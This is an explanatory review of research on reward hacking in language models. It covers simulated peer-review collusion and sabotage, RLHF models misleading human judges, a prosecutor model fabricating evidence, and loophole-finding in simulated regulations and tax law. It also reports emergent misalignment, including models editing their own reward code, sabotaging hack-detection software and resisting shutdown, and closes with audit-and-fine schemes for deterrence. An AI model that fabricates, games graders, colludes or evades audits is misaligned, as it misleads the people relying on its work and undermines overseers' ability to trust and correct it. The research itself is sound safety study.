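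Large conferences often let reviewers bid for the papers they want to read. If the conference grants each ally's bid with probability $\pi$, the chance that at least one ally reviews the paper is at least

$$1-(1-\pi)^m$$

If 19 allies bid on a paper and the conference grants 10 per cent of bids, the chance that at least one of them reviews it is about 86 per cent, regardless of the size of the reviewer pool. When a simulated conference granted 30 per cent of bids, collusion got 71 per cent of the group's papers accepted. A conference could prevent this by limiting the chance that any reviewer is assigned a particular paper.

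Collusion changed which papers the conference accepted, while sabotage weakened the link between a paper's scores and its quality. Groups gained more from sabotage than individuals did, because any member's paper might take the place a competitor lost.

Li and colleagues also ran 90 conferences in which language models made the decisions. Under a fixed submission limit, members of a colluding group run by a DeepSeek model sabotaged outsiders at 75 per cent of opportunities, compared with 12 per cent for reviewers outside the groups. When the researchers told members to count only their own papers, their sabotage rate fell to 39 per cent. As authors, a Qwen model fabricated results in more than half of its papers and the DeepSeek model in fewer than 1 per cent.

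The rates depend on the simulation's rules, including a 1 per cent chance that the conference would audit a dishonest review, so they are not forecasts for real conferences. The models were responding to written instructions and had not been trained on the outcomes. If a model were trained on acceptances while it also reviewed competing papers, the training would reward it for sabotage whenever a harsh review freed a place for its own work.

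## Models that learn to persuade examiners or find loopholes

A model can get incorrect work accepted by making it more convincing or by finding a loophole in the rules. Researchers have studied both by training models against fallible judges and simulated regulations.

### Judges with three minutes to decide

Many chatbots are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a simulated examiner sets the reward by predicting ordinary people's verdicts. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes a model's mistakes harder to spot.

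In one task, a model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it against two predictors, one built from verdicts on such questions and the other from votes on a public site where people compare chatbots. In the other task, a model wrote Python programs. A pilot study had found that people checking programs wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest of about 34 tests for each problem.

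Wen and colleagues then paid 35 people to judge the story answers and ten students to judge the programs, allowing three minutes per answer and ten minutes per program. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether the work came from before or after the training.

| Task and reward | False-acceptance rate before | After | Judges' overall error rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
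| Stories, specific predictor | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, general predictor | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The paper's headline increases of 24.1 and 18.3 per cent are in percentage points. In relative terms, the judges accepted about 60 per cent more of the wrong work in both cases. These rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Across all the work, the judges' approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while correctness barely changed.

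With the general predictor, about half the story answers were correct both before and after training. $J$ is then roughly one minus twice the judges' error rate, so it fell from about 0.18 to 0.04. With the specific predictor, the judges were wrong more than half the time after training.

Both versions of the story model invented evidence, but the trained one did it more plausibly, such as by citing official-sounding statistics. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so the judges stopped reading it and relied on their own tests, which incorrect programs often passed. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often.

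### A dispute over the missing story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original experiment's code and found that the predictors never saw the stories. The model being trained saw only the first 500 or so tokens (word fragments) of stories that averaged about 5,000. In 86 to 88 per cent of cases, the shortened text did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the model could only learn to argue well. When they reran the experiment, the model chose the same answer letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question.

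Chandna and colleagues repeated the story task with the general predictor, this time giving the full story to both the model and the predictor. They also switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they removed the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the original model learned nothing useful, but it probably does not fully explain why that model's accuracy fell as its reward rose.

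The researchers did not repeat the study with human judges or rerun the programming task, in which the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They would be somewhat surprised if the missing text explained most of the effect.

A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that shortening texts is common in practice, and that they withheld the story from the predictor to imitate a person with no time to check a long document.

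The critics are right that the story results are weak evidence about ordinary chatbot training, where a developer would normally let the model read what it is asked about. But real examiners, like the one in the experiment, often lack the evidence to check a claim. Peer reviewers seldom see the raw data, and the IRS has no receipts for a decorator's supplies. In the experiment, the model couldn't find the answer either. An AI tax preparer would usually have the client's documents, so a closer comparison needs a model that knows the facts and an examiner that does not verify them.

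### A prosecutor rewarded for convictions

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, came close to this arrangement. They used records of 1,221 criminal trials held at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. One model played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence. Another played a juror and reported, after each of three exchanges, how likely it was to convict. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutor's reward was

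$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0$$

where $\mu_0$ is the juror's initial probability of conviction and $\mu_3$ is the probability after the third exchange. The reward did not depend on whether the prosecutor's claims were true or the defendant was guilty.

The untrained 4-billion-parameter prosecutor raised a stubborn juror's probability from 10 per cent by an average of 49 percentage points. After 100 training steps, the increase was 86 points. Over the same period, the prosecutor's invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. It also misrepresented real evidence more often and pressed the juror to change its mind.

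The prosecutor fabricated more often when the juror was more sceptical. At the end of training, it used false information in 73 per cent of trials before a neutral juror and in nearly all trials before a stubborn one. An institution that demands stronger evidence without checking it could also lead a model being trained to fabricate more, because invented evidence would become more valuable.

Some honest methods, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. Training could have favoured only these methods, but the reward did not distinguish them from the dishonest ones.

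The prosecutor models did not always seem to recognise their own fabrications. Wei and colleagues showed them claims the models had made up and asked whether each was a true fact about the case. Models from later in training mistook fabrications for facts more often than earlier ones did, even when judging the same claims. When the researchers also trained the models to recognise fabrications, the models learned to do so almost perfectly but still used dishonest methods about as much as before.

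Instructions on which methods were acceptable helped at first, but the effect wore off as training continued. Penalties worked better. The researchers had another model check each trial for 11 kinds of dishonest or coercive persuasion, and deducted 0.3 from the reward for each kind it found. This cut the use of these tactics by 55 to 57 per cent, but the prosecutors' persuasiveness then improved by only about a quarter. Penalties reduced coercion more than they reduced falsehoods. Adding a small set of honest examples before training worked best.

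### Buyers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) rewarded models for winning over simulated audiences. Two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. For each subject, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. The researchers then retrained the model on the winning versions. This is similar to the repeated selection of accepted tax returns described earlier, but with only one round.

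The table shows how far each retrained model's win rate against its original exceeded 50%, and what share of the retrained model's messages contained false or misleading claims.

| Task | Model | Extra wins (percentage points) | False or misleading before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.1 | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Sales | Llama | 6.3 | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 2.4 | 5.7% | 7.0% |
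| Elections | Llama | 4.2 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 5.4 | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.8 | 7.8% | 6.6% |

False claims increased in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. But false claims and persuasiveness did not always rise together. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate without winning more buyers, and Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. The increases also look larger as percentages because the starting figures were small. Qwen's 139 per cent rise in social media disinformation amounts to about two more posts in every hundred. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in misrepresentation, but the two figures come from different training methods.

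Some of what these models learned also worked on people. El and Zou showed participants pairs of product descriptions, and the participants preferred the one from a retrained Llama model in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 per cent. In Cheng and You's *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a model trained to persuade one language model also became more persuasive to two others. A policy trained against a simulated examiner could therefore learn tactics that also work on the real one.

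### Seventy-two simulated rule systems

Persuasion exploits the examiner's judgement, whereas a loophole would get past even an examiner who applied the rules perfectly. Liu and colleagues built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems, to test whether ordinary reward-seeking leads a model to find loopholes.

They rebuilt 32 of the systems from real regulations on subjects such as insider trading, bankruptcy and drug patents, and removed the amendments that legislators or regulators had later added to close loopholes. For another 20, they invented regulations and planted loopholes in them. For the last 20, they moved the same loopholes into fantasy worlds, such as a magical academy, so that a model could not recognise a real institution.

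The policy, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, receives the text of the rules, the list of outcomes that earn or lose points, and any patches added so far. It never receives the original amendments or the details of how the simulation works. Its instructions are to produce a plan that scores highly, and they do not mention loopholes.

A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, plays the institution. It translates the plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their consequences under rules written in advance, and adds up the points. The reward for a valid plan is

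$$R = \eta + q$$

where $\eta$ is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't, and $q$ runs from 0 to 1 according to how the plan ranks against others in its group. A plan that breaks a patch earns nothing. After each round, Gemini writes a new patch for every loophole that worked, so the policy has to find a different one or a way around the patch. It gets ten rounds of six plans for each system.

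Liu and colleagues measured success by counting how many of the removed amendments matched a loophole the model had found. They compared training against three methods that gave the same model the same number of attempts without updating it. In one-shot sampling, the model wrote 60 plans. Repeated prompting showed the model the growing list of patches, and evolutionary search combined and altered its better plans.

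| Method | Real regulations | Invented regulations | Fantasy worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| One-shot sampling | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |

On the real regulations, 91 per cent of the loopholes found through training matched an amendment, compared with 84 per cent of those found by one-shot sampling. Four other models trained in the same way found loopholes that matched 46 to 52 per cent of the amendments.

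### What the training added

The results are good evidence that a model told to score highly under a set of rules will propose loopholes, but much weaker evidence that training makes it better at this. One-shot sampling found most of what training found on the real regulations and did better than training in the fantasy worlds. The 7.5-point gap on the real regulations amounts to less than one extra amendment per regulation, if each regulation has ten amendments as the one on airline tickets did.

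The gap was already present with the first loophole found during training, which matched 44 per cent of the amendments on average, compared with 34 per cent for one-shot sampling. Some of those first loopholes may have come from the opening round, before training had changed the model.

The matching is also generous. One plan for saving money on flights combined so many tricks that it matched nine of the ten amendments. Human annotators agreed with the matching on 93 of 100 pairs, which supports the individual matches. But a plan that mentions many possibilities still gets credit for all of them, whether or not anyone could carry it out.

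Memory probably helped too, because the original loopholes and the reforms that closed them are public. In the drug patent system, the policy's first patches followed the order of the real reforms in 2003 and 2013, and its later ones were changes that Congress has debated but not passed. The model may have read about all of these before the experiment. But memory can't be the whole explanation, since the policy also found about half of the loopholes in the fantasy worlds.

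Liu and colleagues describe the loopholes as emerging without being requested. That is accurate of the instructions, but the experiment strongly steers the policy towards loopholes. The researchers chose regulations known to have them, told the model to maximise points, listed the loopholes already closed and gave a higher reward for beating the record. A tax preparer's reward need not include any of these features.

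Another weakness is that Gemini simulates the institution, and a plan that works on Gemini might fail with a lawyer. Human annotators judged 90 per cent of Gemini's translations of plans into actions to be reasonable. The researchers also asked the policy model which of two plans would score higher, and it was right only 54 per cent of the time. They take this as evidence that the policy had not simply learned what Gemini scores highly. The evidence is only partial, because training can reinforce a habit that raises scores without teaching the model to predict them.

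### Why penalties and patches did not stop it

Liu and colleagues multiplied all the point deductions by factors from 0 to 20. Larger deductions delayed the discovery of the first loophole but hardly changed how many the policy eventually found. One probable reason is that deductions apply to bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, which a good loophole avoids. Standard ways of restraining training also had little effect. In a test on three regulations, the strongest reduced the share of amendments matched from 70 to 57 per cent, mainly by making the model's plans less varied.

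Patches often blocked a particular plan but left the underlying mechanism in place. In five longer runs of 100 rounds, the policy kept finding loopholes throughout, though its scores usually peaked early. Later plans often used the same mechanism, reworded to fit the patches. The patches still had some effect, and by the last round no plans were passing in four of the five systems. Most of the systems had dozens of patches by then, so the rules may also have blocked some honest plans.

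Liu and colleagues also had the model review its own plans, and it flagged only 37 per cent of the loopholes as exploitative. It caught those with obvious legal or ethical problems but missed those that relied on vague procedures or on how several rules interact. It frequently refused when asked outright to hack a system, but almost never when asked to earn a high score under the same rules. Developers therefore can't rely on refusals to show when training has begun to reward loopholes.

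### Asking for tax strategies directly

In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) deliberately looked for loopholes. They translated a small set of company and tax laws into computer code and searched for ways to arrange a multinational business. Arrangements that do the same business should leave roughly the same profit after tax, but the profits fell into distinct levels. By checking which laws the most profitable arrangements relied on, they could trace a notorious avoidance scheme that companies used from about 2000 to 2020.

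The scheme was already known, and the researchers chose laws that contained it, so the search was much easier than looking through a whole tax code. Language models only helped translate descriptions into code, and their mistakes were the main obstacle to using more laws.

For *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) assembled 36 known US tax strategies, mostly from the IRS's public list of abusive transactions, and spent at least nine hours of expert time on each. For each case, they gave two models the text of the relevant law, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, and asked for a strategy. OpenAI's o1-preview produced a fully workable one in 11 of the 36 cases and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7. One of o1-preview's strategies appeared to be new, since the researchers found no earlier description of it in court decisions or IRS documents.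 Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do considerably better.

The study also shows how acceptance and correctness can differ within tax law. A "viable" strategy has enough legal support that a taxpayer who discloses it may avoid penalties, while a "correct" one would also survive in court. Many strategies are viable but not correct, and taxpayers who use them hope that nobody checks. Rewarding a model whenever a client escaped penalties would not train it to choose correct strategies over merely viable ones.

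Models were unreliable judges of this difference. The researchers altered one step in each of the 36 strategies so that the strategy clearly failed. OpenAI's o3 still called 12 of the altered strategies viable, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro approved 14 and Claude Sonnet 4 approved 20. When the models graded newly generated strategies, their grades correlated with an expert's at only 0.30 to 0.48. Training a strategy-writing model against such a grader would reward many strategies that don't work.

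### Finding loopholes before taxpayers do

All three teams argue that public authorities should use these methods first. Fratrič and colleagues suggest testing every new law and publishing the results. Liu and colleagues propose the same kind of test before a rule takes effect, with legal experts checking each possible loophole the model generates. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 strategies to researchers at the IRS but published only five, to avoid helping people who sell tax avoidance.

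The case is strongest for draft laws. If an official finds a loophole before a law passes, the legislature can easily change the wording. Once the law is in force, a taxpayer can use a loophole immediately, and closing it may take years. An authority that finds a loophole in existing law may also have to keep it secret until the legislature acts.

However, advisers can run the same search, and their clients have a lot of money at stake. SocioHack also suggests that finding a loophole isn't enough to close it, since patches often missed the underlying mechanism. An authority could run the search again on the amended rule and check that the amendment doesn't catch honest taxpayers.

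### Whether reward hacking spreads

Habits learned under one reward can carry over to similar tasks. Wei and colleagues' prosecutor models also invented more facts when they played house sellers and nutritionists, roles they had not trained for. In SocioHack, the best of several versions of a model trained only on real regulations matched over 15 points more of the planted loopholes than models trained directly on the systems containing them. Selecting the best version somewhat favors that model in the comparison.

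More seriously, a model that learns to cheat on tasks may become untrustworthy in general. Denison and colleagues found an early sign of this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on a series of tasks it could game, starting with flattery, and then gave it access to the code that calculated its own reward. The model altered the code in 45 of 32,768 trials. A comparison model without this training never did so in 100,000 trials.

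MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a much larger effect in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training process that they knew allowed such cheating. One trick was to end a program early with a signal that made the tests appear to pass. As the model learned to cheat, it also did worse on unrelated tests of its conduct. When asked to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the software 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training improved its behaviour in conversation, but it continued to misbehave on longer tasks it carried out by itself.

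How far the cheating spread to other misconduct depended on how the model's instructions described it. When MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated on nearly every task, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. They argue that a model normally associates cheating with other bad behaviour, and that permission breaks the association.

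Taylor and colleagues found a similar spread of bad behavior in *School of Reward Hacks*, also from 2025. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to imitate harmless tricks, such as stuffing a text with the words a grader was looking for. In tests, the model then gave harmful advice and resisted being shut down. This suggests that the problem isn't limited to Anthropic's models or to programming, though GPT-4.1 was trained here by imitation rather than reward.

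Both experiments made cheating unusually easy to learn. MacDiarmid and colleagues supplied the tricks and chose tasks where those tricks worked, while Taylor and colleagues trained almost entirely on examples of cheating. The experiments show what can happen once a model cheats regularly, but not how often ordinary training makes a model do so.

No experiment has tested whether training on an institution's decisions has the same effect. If the explanation about associations is right, the effect should depend on what the model learns to do. Forging a receipt is recognisably dishonest, while using a permitted deduction in an unintended way may not be, so learning to forge receipts would be more likely to lead to other misconduct. On the same explanation, it may also be risky to tell a model to be truthful while rewarding falsehoods that get accepted, as El and Zou's experiment did, because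 the model would be learning to do something it had been told was wrong.

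## Audits and fines as part of the reward

A developer can add audits to the reward, so that the model loses points when a closer check shows that its accepted work is false. Tax authorities already audit and fine people in a similar way, and economists have spent decades working out how many audits and how large a fine it takes to keep taxpayers honest.

### Weighing the gain against the risk

In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) treats an offence as an ordinary choice, which a person makes if he expects to gain more from it than from using his time and money in other ways. Offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different amounts. An authority can therefore reduce offences by raising either the chance of punishment or its size.

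In 1972 the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied this idea to tax evasion, treating the taxpayer as an investor. He can make the safe investment by reporting his income and paying a known tax, or the risky one by hiding it, which saves him the tax if the authority doesn't notice but brings a penalty if it does.

Suppose a false claim saves $1,000 in tax. The authority detects it with probability $p$, takes back the $1,000 and adds a fine of $F$ times that amount. The average gain from the claim is

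$$1000(1-p) - 1000pF = 1000\,[1 - p(1+F)]$$

so the claim pays unless $p(1+F)$ exceeds 1. If the chance of detection is 10 per cent, the fine has to be more than nine times the tax saved.

For someone who cares only about the average outcome, a 1 per cent chance of a $100,000 fine is as bad as a 10 per cent chance of a $10,000 fine. Audits cost money and fines don't, so this seems to favour rare audits with very large fines. But Becker noted that people with experience of the courts generally thought the chance of punishment mattered more than its severity, and that no prominent theory explained why. Not all studies of tax evasion agree with them. In 1978, Friedland and colleagues found that large fines deterred evasion better than frequent audits.

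### How large the fine has to be

RL favours outputs that earn more on average, so similar arithmetic applies to a model in training, even though it doesn't fear punishment. The example tax office accepts 95 per cent of correct filings and every filing with a hidden error. Suppose each acceptance earns one point, and the developer audits each accepted filing with probability $p$. An audit finds a hidden error with probability $d$ and never flags a correct filing. A filing that fails the audit loses its point and a further $F$ points.

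A filing with a hidden error then earns $1 - pd(1+F)$ on average, while an honest one earns 0.95. Training favours honest filings only if

$$pd(1+F) > 0.05$$

The table shows the fine that $F$ must exceed, in multiples of the reward for acceptance.

| Accepted filings audited | Audits find every hidden error | Audits find half | Audits find a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 11.5 | 24 | 124 |
| 2% | 1.5 | 4 | 24 |
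| 5% | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 20% | No fine needed | No fine needed | 1.5 |

The top row matches the share of individual returns that the IRS had audited for recent tax years. If $d$ is zero, a fine of any size has no effect. For example, an audit cannot find cash earnings that left no trace, so the model would never pay the fine for omitting them.

The 0.05 in the formula is the advantage that hidden errors have over honest work at this office. The advantage is much larger where most honest submissions are rejected. In the earlier example, a journal accepts a fifth of honest papers and half of those using a particular trick. The trick has a lower expected reward than honest work only when $pd(1+F)$ exceeds 0.6. If the journal audited 2 per cent of accepted papers and always detected the trick in those it audited, the fine would have to be more than 29 times the reward for acceptance.

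Moya and colleagues reach a similar condition in a more general setting. They prove that no method that uses only the verifier's decisions can guarantee fewer accepted errors without sacrificing correct work. Auditing some accepted answers makes such a guarantee possible, but only if the correction from the audits outweighs the rewards that accepted errors still earn.

### A cheap reward model as the regulator

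In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested deterrence theory on small open models with one to two billion parameters. They treated the model in training as a firm and a smaller reward model, a network that scores answers, as its regulator. They used two larger reward models to measure true quality. This measure is also imperfect, but two independent judge models agreed with it on about 86 per cent of test pairs.

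Economists use the word "rent" for income that someone gains by working the rules instead of producing anything useful. Wang and colleagues define it as the regulator's score minus the quality score, after putting both on the same scale. Their capture index measures how much of the improvement in the regulator's score is rent:

$$\text{capture index} = 1 - \frac{\text{rise in quality score}}{\text{rise in regulator's score}}$$

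If the regulator's score rises by 2 and the quality score by 1.2, the index is 0.4. An index of 0 means all the improvement is real, 1 means none of it is, and anything above 1 means quality fell.

The researchers trained Qwen and Llama policies for 600 steps against regulators built from the same two model families. They also tested the models on 300 ordinary factual questions and on questions about 300 things that don't exist, such as the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014", which an honest model would say it couldn't verify.

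| Policy | Regulator | Capture index | Invented details about things that don't exist | Left factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | – | 83% | 10% |
| Llama | Before training | – | 95% | 21% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 97% | 10% |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 30% | 98% |

Neither regulator could check facts, and each rewarded a different substitute for accuracy. The Qwen regulator gave higher scores to confident, specific answers than to honest uncertainty, so policies trained against it invented details almost every time. The Llama regulator gave higher scores to answers that looked diligent, and policies trained against it often explained how to look up an answer without giving one.

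The scores before training don't fully explain the results. The Llama regulator initially scored the Llama policy's inventions higher than honest uncertainty, yet that policy invented much less after training. This may be because deflecting the question scored even higher.

The regulators also failed to detect when a policy agreed with a user's wrong answer, and gave these responses about the same score as others. Such agreement was common before training and didn't become more common, because it earned no extra reward.

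Average quality levelled off instead of falling, probably because the researchers penalised the policies for moving far from their starting point. But under the Llama regulator, the share of factual questions answered correctly fell from 41 to 21 per cent for the Qwen policy and from 35 to 2 per cent for the Llama policy. This serious damage didn't show in the average, which was measured on prompts that rarely tested whether a model would admit that it didn't know something.

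Regulators scored answers from policies in their own family slightly higher, but those policies didn't exploit them any more successfully. Training the regulator on more data reduced capture a lot. When the researchers simply picked the answer that the regulator scored highest out of 64, the capture index averaged 0.42 for regulators trained on 5,000 comparisons and 0.17 for those trained on 80,000.

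### Frequent small fines or rare large ones

Wang and colleagues then added audits when training the Qwen policy under the Qwen regulator. Unaudited answers received the regulator's score as their reward, while audited answers received the quality score minus a fine of $F$ for each unit of rent above a tolerance. 90 per cent of the starting model's answers met this tolerance.

The researchers compared three audit rates and adjusted the fine so that the expected fine, $p \times F$, was always 1. If only the expected fine mattered, all three rates should have deterred equally well. Because the audits fed the quality score into training, they judged the results by how often two independent models preferred the trained policy's answer to the starting model's.

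| Audits | Fine, $F$ | Preferred to the starting model | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| 2% at random | 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| 5% at random | 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| 20% at random | 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| 5% at random | 0 | 68.0% | 0.37 |
| Every answer | – | 75.7% | −0.26 |

Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with severe fines, which halved the capture index but barely improved the answers. Each tenfold rise in the audit rate improved the result by 3.9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5). Most of the gain came from raising the audit rate from 2 to 5 per cent, and raising it further to 20 per cent added only half a point.

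One reason is that rare, large fines make the training signal very noisy. The researchers generated eight answers to each prompt and compared each answer's reward with the average of the other seven. Suppose all eight answers are equally bad and would each score 1, but an audit reduces one score to −25. That answer gets an advantage of −26, while the other seven get about +3.7 each, although they are just as bad. These errors cancel out over many prompts, but a few fined answers can dominate a single update. When the auditor checks 2 per cent of answers, about 85 per cent of groups contain no audited answer. The most negative advantage was −28.7 at that rate, compared with −7.5 when the auditor checked 20 per cent.

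The comparison also slightly favours frequent audits for two other reasons. First, an audited answer loses its rent in addition to being fined, so the full expected penalty on rent above the tolerance is $p(1+F)$, which rises from 1.02 at the lowest audit rate to 1.20 at the highest. Second, more audits make the scores used in training more accurate. Wang and colleagues tested this effect by auditing 5 per cent of answers without a fine, which improved the result by 1.4 points, compared with 4.3 points with a fine. They didn't repeat the test at 20 per cent, where more accurate scores could account for more of the gain.

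Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* that a heavier fine was a poor substitute for more audits. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems. The model had already learned to cheat in about a quarter of its answers by writing its own test for the grader to run. A reliable set of tests served as the audit. In the standard version, an answer that failed the audit lost the three points it had earned for passing the grader's test and another three as a fine.

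With this fine, auditing a fifth of the passing answers almost eliminated cheating, but auditing a tenth left it at 40 to 45 per cent. Quadrupling the fine at the lower audit rate initially cut cheating to 2 per cent, but the rate rose to 10 per cent by the end of the run and reached 45 per cent within ten steps of further training.

Some fine was still necessary. If every passing answer in a group is a cheat and the audit only cancels their rewards, all the answers score the same and the model learns nothing from that group. In one comparison, auditing without a fine left cheating at 46 per cent, while adding the standard fine to the same audit rule reduced it to 0.04 per cent.

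These results come from small models, and most of Li and colleagues' tests of audit rates and fines used one or two runs per setting. The results support the courts' view that certainty matters more than severity, but part of the reason is unrelated to human psychology. A policy learns from the particular fines it receives, so it learns less reliably when fines are rare.

### Random and targeted audits

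An auditor can choose submissions at random or pick those that look suspicious. In Wang and colleagues' targeted version, the auditor checked an answer whenever the regulator scored it much higher than did a second reward model that takes little compute. The policy trained this way won 73.1 per cent of comparisons, the highest rate among policies trained with partial audits.

The targeted rule also used more audits than planned. The researchers set it to check 5 per cent of the starting model's answers, but the rate rose to 8.2 per cent because the two reward models disagreed more as the policy changed. Targeting improved the result by 0.26 percentage points per thousand audits, compared with 0.28 for random auditing at 5 per cent. Targeting looks better against random auditing at 20 per cent, which used 2.4 times as many audits and improved the result slightly less.

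When a rule is fixed, the policy can also learn to avoid it. Tax economists look for this kind of avoidance around thresholds where a higher tax rate or closer scrutiny begins. They fit a smooth curve to the reported figures farther from the threshold and check whether more people than the curve predicts report figures just below the threshold. They call such a cluster bunching. The auditors in Gujarat produced a similar cluster when they reported pollution readings just under the legal limit.

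Wang and colleagues looked for bunching in the gap between the two reward models' scores. Just below the audit threshold, they found 3.7 per cent more answers than the curve predicted, compared with 0.1 per cent under random audits. The difference of 3.6 points has a confidence interval from −0.2 to 7.6, which includes zero, so it is only a weak sign that the policy learned to stay under the threshold. The audit rate also rose, so the policy didn't avoid audits on a large scale.

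Targeting made far more difference in Li and colleagues' programming experiment. They audited a third of the passing answers and applied the standard fine. When they picked answers at random, cheating reached 46 to 56 per cent, about the same as the 53 per cent without audits. When they started with the groups that had the fewest passing answers, cheating almost disappeared within about ten steps, with half as many audits.

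This worked because a cheating answer gets a larger advantage when few other answers pass. If only one answer in a group of 16 passes, its advantage is 3.75. If 12 pass, each gets about 0.56. Catching a cheat that is the only passing answer therefore reverses a much stronger push towards cheating.

The audit formula suggests why the random audits failed. If the chance of an audit is one in three, audits always detect cheating, and the fine equals the reward for passing, a cheat that always passes still earns a third of that reward on average. Honest work earns more only on problems the model can solve more than a third of the time. On harder problems, cheating probably still earned more.

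The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Wang and colleagues audited a gradual overstatement of quality, while Li and colleagues tried to stop a cheat that the model had already learned. Li and colleagues' rule also depends on comparing many answers to the same prompt. A tax authority receives only one return from each taxpayer, so it could not choose audits this way, but a developer using a simulated examiner could.

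Random audits deter a policy only if it cannot predict them, so *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random checks as well as checks triggered by suspicious behaviour.

### What people do after a tax audit

Being audited often changes what taxpayers report in later years. The basic deterrence model does not predict this, because it assumes that taxpayers already know the audit rate and the fine and so would learn nothing new from an audit.

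In *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) studied about 380,000 self-employed Americans. The IRS audited more than 3,000 of them face to face for tax year 2014 and almost 14,000 by post. The researchers compared how much the audited taxpayers' reported tax changed afterwards with the change among similar taxpayers who had no audit.

When a face-to-face audit began before the taxpayer filed the next return, reported tax rose by 42 per cent, or about $2,500, over the first two years. Postal audits that began this early lowered reported tax by 3 per cent in the first year and 6 per cent in the second. Postal audits that began after the taxpayer had filed the next return raised reported tax on the return after that by 26 per cent.

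The researchers could not explain the difference in timing. People may not take postal audits seriously, which could explain why some have a weaker effect. In an earlier survey, most people whom the IRS had audited by post said they had never been audited. A postal audit costs $564 on average and a face-to-face audit costs $6,418, so an authority can do about 11 postal audits for the price of one face-to-face audit. But frequent audits may deter very little if taxpayers don't recognise them as audits.

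The IRS doesn't choose most of these taxpayers at random, so the comparison depends on how well the researchers matched them. Random audits avoid this problem. *How long lasting are the effects of audits* describes a British programme that randomly audits about 2,800 taxpayers a year, so any given taxpayer has a 0.03 per cent chance of being chosen. Audited taxpayers reported more tax for at least five years afterwards.

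Fear of a fine can't be the only reason audited taxpayers later report more accurately. *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties* studied random audits in Norway that carried no penalty. Taxpayers whose errors the authority found still reported more accurately for six years. Christiansen (2024), in *Dynamic effects of tax audits and the role of intentions*, used auditors' notes on whether people had seemed willing to comply. Self-employed people who had made honest mistakes reported more accurately after the audit, probably because they had learned the rules. The extra tax from this group over five years came to 340 per cent of what the audits had uncovered.

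An audit that finds nothing can make a taxpayer less compliant. *Behavioral responses to taxpayer audits* found that British taxpayers became less compliant after random audits classed them as compliant, while those caught by the audits became more compliant. Some of those who passed may have been evaders who learned that the authority could not detect their evasion. *The Deterrence Effect of Real-World Operational Tax Audits* found that reported income rose after audits in general, but not after those that found no extra income.

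Audits also fail to deter if the authority can't collect the unpaid tax it finds, because a firm that keeps most of the money has little reason to stop evading. *Detection Without Deterrence* (Best, Shah and Waseem, 2021) studied random audits of firms that paid value added tax in Pakistan. The audits found evasion at almost a third of firms, but those firms did not comply better afterwards. *A Bird in the Hand*, Best's later account of the same programme, reports that the authority recovered only 22 per cent of the unpaid tax it detected.

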